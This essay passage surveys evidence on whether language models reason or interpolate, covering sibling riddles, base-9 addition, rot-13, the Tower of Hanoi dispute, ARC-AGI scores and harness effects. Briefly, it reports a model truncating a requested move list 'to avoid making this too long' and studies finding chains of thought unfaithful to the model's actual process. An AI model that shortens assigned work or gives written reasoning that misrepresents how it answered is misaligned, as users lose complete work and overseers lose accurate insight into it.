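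He says models have similar trouble with the Monty Hall problem. In the standard puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. If the doors are glass and the contestant has already picked the car, switching always loses, but a model that has read the standard puzzle many times may still recommend switching.

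Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, measured how often models fail, which anecdotes like these don't show. They used a short riddle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself. It is 5 if she has four sisters and one brother, and 2 if she has one sister and four brothers.

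GPT-4 answered four versions of the problem 60 times each. The versions differed only in the numbers and the order of the siblings. GPT-4 was almost always right on the version whose correct answer is 2 and almost always wrong on the one whose correct answer is 5. Over 60 trials, a success rate typically varies by only six or seven percentage points by chance, so luck cannot explain the gap. The pattern was the same whether the prompt encouraged the model to think carefully or allowed it to reply only with a number.

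Nezhurina and colleagues also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is also M + 1, and a model has to know that Alice is a girl to get it. Models handled the controls well but failed when they had to count Alice from her brother's point of view, so their trouble with the riddle did not come from the arithmetic or the word "sister".

This is strong evidence that models are sensitive to details that should not matter, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the cause. Chollet says models do well with numbers that are common in online copies of the riddle and badly with others, but confirming this would require counting how often each version appears in the training data. Success rates also varied widely between versions of such riddles for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which OpenAI and DeepSeek trained to write long chains of thought.

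### Base 9 and a simple cipher

Researchers can also change the rules of a task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models what they called counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the method. In 27 + 45, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so it gives 3 and carries 1. The left column is then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73.

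A low score might just mean that a model misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and his co-authors added comprehension checks. For base 9, a check could ask which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, with or without a chain of thought. In most cases, though, the models scored above chance. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), which counts 11 altered tasks, describes the finding as some abstract ability combined with narrow procedures that do not transfer easily.

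People would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, since they have practised base 10 for years. A gap between the two bases therefore doesn't show whether a model has only memorised sums or understands carrying but has had less practice in base 9. The above-chance scores are evidence against pure recall, but the gap suggests that the model's method isn't fully general.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues kept the rule fixed and varied how likely the correct answer was as a sequence of words. One of their tasks was rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that CAT becomes PNG. Decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and only 13% when it was unlikely.

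McCoy and colleagues trace this to training models to predict likely text. Suppose a model is slightly unsure of one letter, so that the cipher favours the right decoding over a near miss by 50 to 1. If the near miss is 200 times as likely as the right decoding to occur in English, the combined odds favour the near miss by 4 to 1. An exact decoder would identify the letter with certainty, so the likelihood of the message would not matter.

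This dependence on training data differs from the one in P3. The model may not have seen the likely message before, and it may be partly carrying out the right procedure, using its knowledge of English where it can't do so reliably. McCoy and his co-authors find it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all. When they later tested OpenAI's o1, it did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

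### School mathematics and contamination

If test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory. Contamination is hard to rule out because companies train models on much of the public internet and rarely publish the data.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics questions, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Models' scores varied between problem sets that differed only in these details, and usually fell when the numbers changed.

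Researchers have also tested models on math problems with added clauses that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the models tested, such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

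Adding an irrelevant clause tests something slightly different from changing the numbers. School problems rarely mention a quantity that the solution doesn't need, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the small kiwis matter. Subtracting them is still a mistake, but it could come from either a wrong guess about the questioner's intention or a memorised pattern of operations.

Contamination can also show up in comparisons with people. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and others at Apple compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Models did worse on the 2025 exam, although people did better. A harder exam would not explain both changes, but a model that had trained on the 2024 questions would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers treat this only as a possible sign of contamination.

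### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

Training a new model on invented problems avoids contamination altogether. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 turns that into CCYN. The training examples included the intermediate string, so the models learned to write it as a short chain of thought before the answer.

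The researchers then asked for combinations of operations missing from the training data. They counted a response as correct only if both the intermediate steps and the answer were right. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems.

| Test problems | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
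|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right. Given IGLLQ, it returned four letters instead of five. The two fine-tuned models, trained on two-step problems, almost always failed on problems with one or three steps.

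Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" outside them. The second row of the table matters most for this claim because the models had practised both operations. They trained on F1 followed by F1, F1 followed by F2, and F2 followed by F1, and then had to apply F2 twice. The models trained from scratch got the intermediate string right every time but almost never got the final answer right.

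The simple explanation is that F1 always comes after F2 in those training examples. A model can therefore apply F1 after every F2, without reading the second instruction, and make no training errors. Marcus's network had a similar problem when it learned to copy only numbers ending in 0. In both cases, the training data fitted the intended rule and a narrower one, and the model learned the narrower one. The length result has the same weakness, since a training set of only four-letter strings gives the model no evidence that length can vary. When the researchers packed the training text to expose the model to a range of lengths, it handled new lengths better.

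Adding a few of the missing combinations, about 0.015% of the data, was also enough for a model to start getting the rest right. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the region the model can handle, but so few examples cannot cover that region densely. The model had apparently already learned most of what it needed, and learned from the extra examples how to combine the parts.

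The study also offers a mathematical argument, which in simplified form is

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how much the sources of the training and test problems differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no problems in common. The inequality gives an upper limit on the test loss, so it does not imply that the loss will be large. Since no loss exceeds B, the limit adds no information once Δ reaches one half, and Δ is 1 when the training strings have four letters and the test strings have five. The inequality also holds for a program that performs every operation correctly.

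The most common objection was to the model's size. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about systems thousands of times larger. He argued that developers could build reasoning models only once language models had become capable enough, so we can learn little about reasoning models from a tiny model's failure.

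A revised version of the study weakens this objection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the two existing models and also trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch, and they found the same pattern. Larger models learned the training problems faster but still failed on problems further from them.

The fine-tuning experiments do not fully answer Goedecke, however. The researchers deliberately chose problems that the existing models answered at random, then fine-tuned the models on about three million examples in this narrow format. The results show how rigidly a large model can learn an unfamiliar notation, but not what Qwen3 would do if someone explained both operations in ordinary English and asked it to apply one of them twice.

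Goedecke also argues that the task is computation, not reasoning, because the model has no reason to consider alternatives, notice a mistake or change course. But moving letters does count as reasoning if reasoning means following a procedure that stays correct on unfamiliar inputs. Still, the experiment leaves out the self-correction that long chains of thought make possible, so it cannot show how much self-correction helps.

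Other experiments give reason to doubt that the written steps produce the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for readable steps. Another study found that in some open models, 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

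Kambhampati suspects that the extra text helps a model retrieve something useful, much as muttering can help a person remember. He calls this approximate retrieval and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. But the network could also be running a procedure internally while it produces the dots. These experiments show that the text is an unreliable record of the process, but they don't show what the process is.

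### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of well-known puzzles and changed their size. The best-known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

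T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same at every size.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which write long chains of thought, and collected 25 answers per puzzle at each size. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of these models did as well or better and used less text. On medium puzzles, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

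Critics of language models saw the result as decisive, as the title of one article in Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, suggests. In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen credited Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing.

Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to get them across. They dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper. This did not change their main finding, since most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

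Lawsen also argued that models run out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows around 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggested that models cut their answers short, and quoted one that had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

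Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models usually make an illegal move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255. An abbreviated list would explain missing moves but not these early errors. Models normally choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, but this randomness did not cause the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with random choices and none when it always chose the most likely token.

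Occasional errors at a constant rate can explain only part of the collapse. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time. If errors are equally likely on every move, the error rate is about 0.17% per move, and the model should still solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but close to zero with eight, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. This fits P3 if long solutions are rare in the training data, but it would also fit a model that tracks the disks less accurately as its text gets longer.

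In his most interesting test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, rather than a list of the moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. A person who wrote such a program would show that they know the method, even if they refused to write out every move.

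But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet, so a model can reproduce one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues therefore excluded code, to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They put the method in the prompt, and models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides. But the method they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to search for the moves itself. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that a model can fail to execute a correct procedure it has been given.

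The comparison between puzzles bears most directly on familiarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi, but on River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong by about the fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the internet contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen argues instead that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among possible moves.

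However, River Crossing with three pairs requires little searching. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them illegal, while eight disks on three pegs have 3⁸ = 6,561 arrangements. Familiarity may well be part of the explanation, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can count the examples in the training data.

In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Goedecke argued more generally that a model may still be reasoning on small puzzles even if it fails on larger ones, and that the size at which it fails may not be fixed. People also have such limits, and few would get through 1,023 moves in their heads without an error.

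By July 2026, some of these results may have been out of date. Sébastien Bubeck, who co-wrote the law of robustness and now works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple findings were wrong and came from a training quirk in obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but he reported no new test and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati thinks that training on more examples and with better reward signals has pushed the limit further out, unevenly, but that most of the time newer models probably still do not learn the underlying algorithm. Both accounts imply that newer models will solve larger puzzles, but they differ on what happens at sizes well beyond those in training.

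### Lower accuracy and no ability

People make similar mistakes on altered problems. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In a well-known classroom experiment, children were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36. Goedecke complains that papers on the limits of machine reasoning often compare models with an ideal reasoner instead of with real people, who make mistakes like these.

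The comparison weakens any argument that infers an absence of reasoning from a wrong answer alone, but it doesn't make the errors equivalent. Most people would correct themselves if asked to reread the question about Moses. Nezhurina and colleagues tried something similar with the Alice riddle, and models often failed to find their mistake or defended the wrong answer with a confident but nonsensical explanation.

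How far accuracy falls also matters. If a model's score drops from 95% to 60% when the numbers change, it still solves many problems that it cannot have memorised, so it has some general ability that it applies unreliably. A drop to zero is more serious, but the cause may be an ambiguous training set, as in the letter experiment, or an impossible puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues noted that when the larger models solved the riddle, their written steps were usually correct, and concluded that reasoning in these models is fragile rather than absent.

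High scores can also mislead. Chollet says developers patched prompts such as the one about steel and feathers one at a time, and that small changes could make the patched prompts fail again. Once researchers publish a test, its questions can also end up in the next model's training data. Nezhurina and colleagues limited N and M to at most seven, which allows only 49 pairs of numbers, so a company could train a model on every one of them. A perfect score would then not show whether the model had learned to count Alice among her brother's sisters. To find out, researchers would need a riddle that the model could not have seen in any form.

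## Puzzles designed to be unlike the training data

By 2019, Chollet had built a collection of problems meant to be new to every test-taker. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, has its own rule, which the solver must infer from three or four examples. The tasks used for official scores are private, and solving one should help little with the next. *Deep Learning with Python* describes ARC-AGI as a game that, at least in theory, people can't practise for.

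Nobody can infer a rule from three examples without making assumptions, since infinitely many formulas fit the values 0, 1 and 4. ARC-AGI therefore fixes the assumptions in advance. Its tasks draw only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a few basic notions about objects, number and space that people seem to be born with. These include the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that a few of them can be counted, and that one shape can lie inside another. The tasks contain no words or facts about the world, so general knowledge should make little difference to the score.

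### One task, step by step

An ARC-AGI grid has up to 30 × 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. In a made-up task, every input shows blue shapes on a black background, and one shape turns red in the output.

1. The first example has shapes of two, three and five cells, and the five-cell shape turns red. It is the largest shape, but it is also the one farthest to the left and the only one touching the edge, so at least three rules fit.
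2. In the second example, the shape that turns red is the largest and touches the edge, but it is on the right. That rules out "farthest to the left".
3. In the third, the largest shape turns red in the middle of the grid, which rules out "touching the edge".
4. The test grid has seven shapes. The solver counts their cells, colours the largest one red and copies everything else unchanged.

The test grid may look nothing like the examples, so copying the answer from the most similar example would not work. The solver has to divide the grid into objects, compare them and drop the rules that stop fitting. People take about 30 seconds to do a task from the first version of ARC-AGI.

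### Search, scale and training during the test

The first method to make progress used hand-written operations instead of a trained network. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into its output. It solved about 20% of the private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the test. The method's weakness is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with program length. A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones.

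Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that scaling models up about 50,000-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, raised scores from 0% to only around 10%. Chollet expects his readers to score above 95%. This is some of the most direct evidence for P5, but it covers only models that answer without much intermediate working.

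The 2024 contest brought the first strong results from deep learning, through test-time training. For each new task, the system runs gradient descent again on that task's examples. It can, for instance, hide one example's output and train the network to produce it from the others. Rotating the grids or swapping the colours creates more training examples. The foundation's paper reports a best score of 53.5%, while the 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives 55.5% for a team called MindsAI.

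Test-time training is still curve fitting, but the system refits the curve when it is given a new task. It gets around P3 by creating training data close to the task instead of extrapolating from the old curve.

OpenAI's o3 used a different approach in December 2024, searching for a solution through long chains of thought. It scored 76% at about $200 per task, and 88% at over $20,000 per task with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize had already seen accuracy rise with computation in o1, an earlier OpenAI model.

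Chollet praised o3's result but qualified it. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI tasks, so the format was familiar even though the test tasks were new. A program could in principle solve any task by trying every possible rule on the examples, and he compared o3's performance, at $20,000 per task, to cracking a code with a supercomputer. o3 also failed on many tasks that people found easy. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also asks whether the score shows intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test.

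### The second version and synthetic practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made brute-force search harder. A task may require applying several rules in sequence, or working out from the examples what a symbol means. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, taking about five minutes per task. The publicly released version of o3 scored about 3%.

A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest, scoring 24% with a network of only four billion weights. The team combined test-time training with training on synthetic data, in this case artificial puzzles. Large commercial models later did far better. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored above 90% on both versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

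The foundation suspects that practice explains much of this rise. Its paper describes how a company could have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. Each private task would still be new, but it would closely resemble many puzzles in the training data. Yadlowsky's small Transformer succeeded in much the same way, by recognising a new function as a member of a family it had trained on.

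The foundation's evidence is a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. ARC-AGI stores each colour as a number. The prompt did not explain which number stood for which colour, but the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC-AGI material, but not that this material produced its score. The public tasks have been online for years, and the foundation says the exposure could have been incidental.

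### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid tasks with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The foundation has made 25 of the games public. It uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

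The designers also tried to measure novelty. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This measures how much the games differ in their rules instead of their appearance, which is more relevant to the argument about reasoning. But it only compares the games with one another, and nobody outside the AI companies can compare them with the models' training data.

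The score rewards learning a game in few moves. For each level that the system completes,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. To save money, the foundation plans to stop a run at about five times the human action count, so a completed level would score at least about 4%. Later levels count more toward the score.

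The foundation has changed this rule since the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human count originally came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for a level could not exceed 1. By April, the foundation was using roughly the median player among those who finished the level and allowing scores of up to 1.15 per level, though the score for a whole game was still capped at 100%.

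The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but an average well below 100% is to be expected when many players don't finish.

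### From under 1% to 62.7%

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. These are official scores on the 55 private games for commercial models, in roughly the order in which the models appeared:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

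The early failures look much like P3 applied to games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by those two models, using language models to help find the errors and people to check them. The two models often identified what a key did without working out what that meant for the game. They also repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves as a result.

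Winning a level could also reinforce a model's mistake about how the game worked. Opus 4.7 misinterpreted clicking as teleporting its character, but the first level of one game was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. Marcus's copying network failed in a similar way.

Opus 5 put games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. They credited its score to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

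### What the model can remember

A harness is the software around a model that gives it a task and manages its memory and actions. The choice of harness greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI investigated the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds only about 42 grids.

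OpenAI turned on two general settings of its own interface. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's stored reasoning and compaction.

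| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest without it. Both runs used the same model, so the difference comes from what the harness let it retain. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle with an unfamiliar game.

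Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those figures come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that on the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games, which would spoil the test. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 with three public games in mind. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. Chollet objects to software designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every user if the tester reports them and the cost. By that standard the 99.9% score is legitimate, though less useful for comparing companies. The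 foundation now publishes both figures.

The launch also raised doubts about OpenAI's reporting. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five results after publication: Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up), a mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol and two medical scores for Anthropic models. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates.

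None of the five was an ARC-AGI-3 score, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI had given that score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and as 99.99% on the live page. The first figure matches the foundation's result at maximum effort, and the second is slightly above the foundation's best result, 99.9%.

### Astra's written models of the games

Astra's notes show more directly how it played. It listed objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it went. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. Another is a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract a second, then shorten the first. ARC Prize calls such notes symbolic world models, meaning written descriptions of a game's parts and how they interact, which a player can use to predict what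 a move will do.

In other experiments, a model's written reasoning has been an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. Astra probably relies more on these notes, at least in the Standard harness, because it has no access to its earlier private reasoning. If a rule it discovered 50 moves ago isn't in the notes, Astra has to work it out again from the moves still visible.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won.

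The 99.9% run was efficient in actions but expensive, at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The foundation also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. The people who were tested had no such tools, so this run is weak evidence of how Astra compares with them. Astra did, however, check its rules against new observations, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often failed to do.

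### Practice on similar games

Training on similar puzzles could explain part of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained it on similar games and rewarded exploration and self-correction. Anthropic has not explained the rise. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from such training, but it cannot inspect the training data.

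The best evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of this type.

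Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, although the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks because it tests commercial models over the companies' own connections. A model that had memorised the winning moves should also score almost as well when the harness discards its reasoning, but Astra's score fell by more than a third.

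Practice on thousands of similar games is harder to rule out. It might teach a model many game mechanics and how to recognise which ones it is facing, which is dense sampling, as in P3. It could also teach a general procedure for unfamiliar games, such as trying each key, writing down the effect and testing a guess before relying on it. That procedure would count as reasoning if it kept working on games unlike those in training, wherever the model learned it. Goddard's small Transformers made a similar switch, from handling familiar functions to handling a whole class, once their training was diverse enough.

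Human testers had practice too, since many of them had presumably played video games. The action count measures how much experience players need inside a game, but not how much they had beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes both, because it compares the range of new situations a system can handle with the knowledge and experience it started from. By that definition, Astra's score cannot show how intelligent it is unless OpenAI discloses what Astra was trained on.

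ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show much improvement in models that use an adapter. It is not among the launch benchmarks that Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. A fourth version of ARC-AGI is not due until early 2027, according to Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### A fixed curve, symbols or a trained network?

Chollet responds to the high scores by arguing that adapting during the test is different in kind from applying a fixed curve. He says an ordinary language model can only retrieve what it has stored, whereas search and test-time training build a solution for the task at hand. The gap between GPT-4.5's and o3's scores fits this account well.

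Chollet did not think the change had removed every limit. In a paper that lists him as a member of the development team, the foundation says that reasoning models work where they have enough knowledge of a subject and a reliable way to check answers. Human reasoning, it says, is not tied to such knowledge. After Astra, Chollet said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected. The foundation did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

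Astra also makes Chollet's distinction between retrieval and adaptation harder to maintain. Judging by the foundation's description of the tests, Astra's weights did not change during a game, and it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". It must have adapted mainly by rereading the growing record of the game before each move. Chollet describes learning from examples in a prompt as retrieving programs that a model memorised in training. If the same process can produce a working model of an unfamiliar game, retrieval and adaptation are not clearly separate.

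Marcus sees the result as support for the neurosymbolic systems he has long favoured, which combine neural networks for recognising patterns with explicit symbols and rules for planning. In April 2026, he described a Tower of Hanoi experiment in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. After training on smaller puzzles, a neurosymbolic system solved 78% of puzzles with four blocks, while two purely neural systems solved none.

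In his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" of 3 September, Marcus called the model's use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating", in a passage that gleem quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also wanted to see more, and nobody yet knows how robust Astra's world models are outside small games with fixed rules. Four days later he said that Astra still fell short of general intelligence by conventional definitions, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

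Astra's notes support Marcus's claim that explicit symbols help with planning, but they give less support to his preferred way of getting them. Designers supplied the planner in the hybrid he praised, whereas Astra invented its own notation and did its own planning in the Standard harness. The PRO-LONG run is closer to his proposal because an ordinary computer executed the programs, but Astra wrote those programs too.

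This leads to a third reading, in which these systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes today's language models as "perceptrons all the way down", after the simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the 1950s. Astra could write and use rules without a separate reasoning engine, though its developers did have to let it keep its work from one move to the next. On this reading, P2 can be true of the network that produces each token while P4 is false of the system as a whole, because the rules are in a text that the network writes, rereads and corrects.

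## Whether scale changes the kind of generalization

According to P5, larger models and more data help only by sampling the same surface more densely. The hand-built ReLU networks that square numbers between 0 and 2 behave this way. Doubling the units from 200 to 400 cuts the largest error inside that range to a quarter, but at an input of 4, where the correct answer is 16, the output only moves from 11.98 to 11.99.

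Large networks are harder to check, but P5 still implies that if scale only refines the coverage of a surface, the loss should fall at a rate that depends on the surface's dimension.

### The rate that interpolation predicts

The test loss of well-trained networks falls in a very regular way as they grow. Over several orders of magnitude, it roughly follows a scaling law,

loss ∝ 1 / N^α

where N is the number of weights and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. A law of the same form, with its own exponent, holds for the amount of training data.

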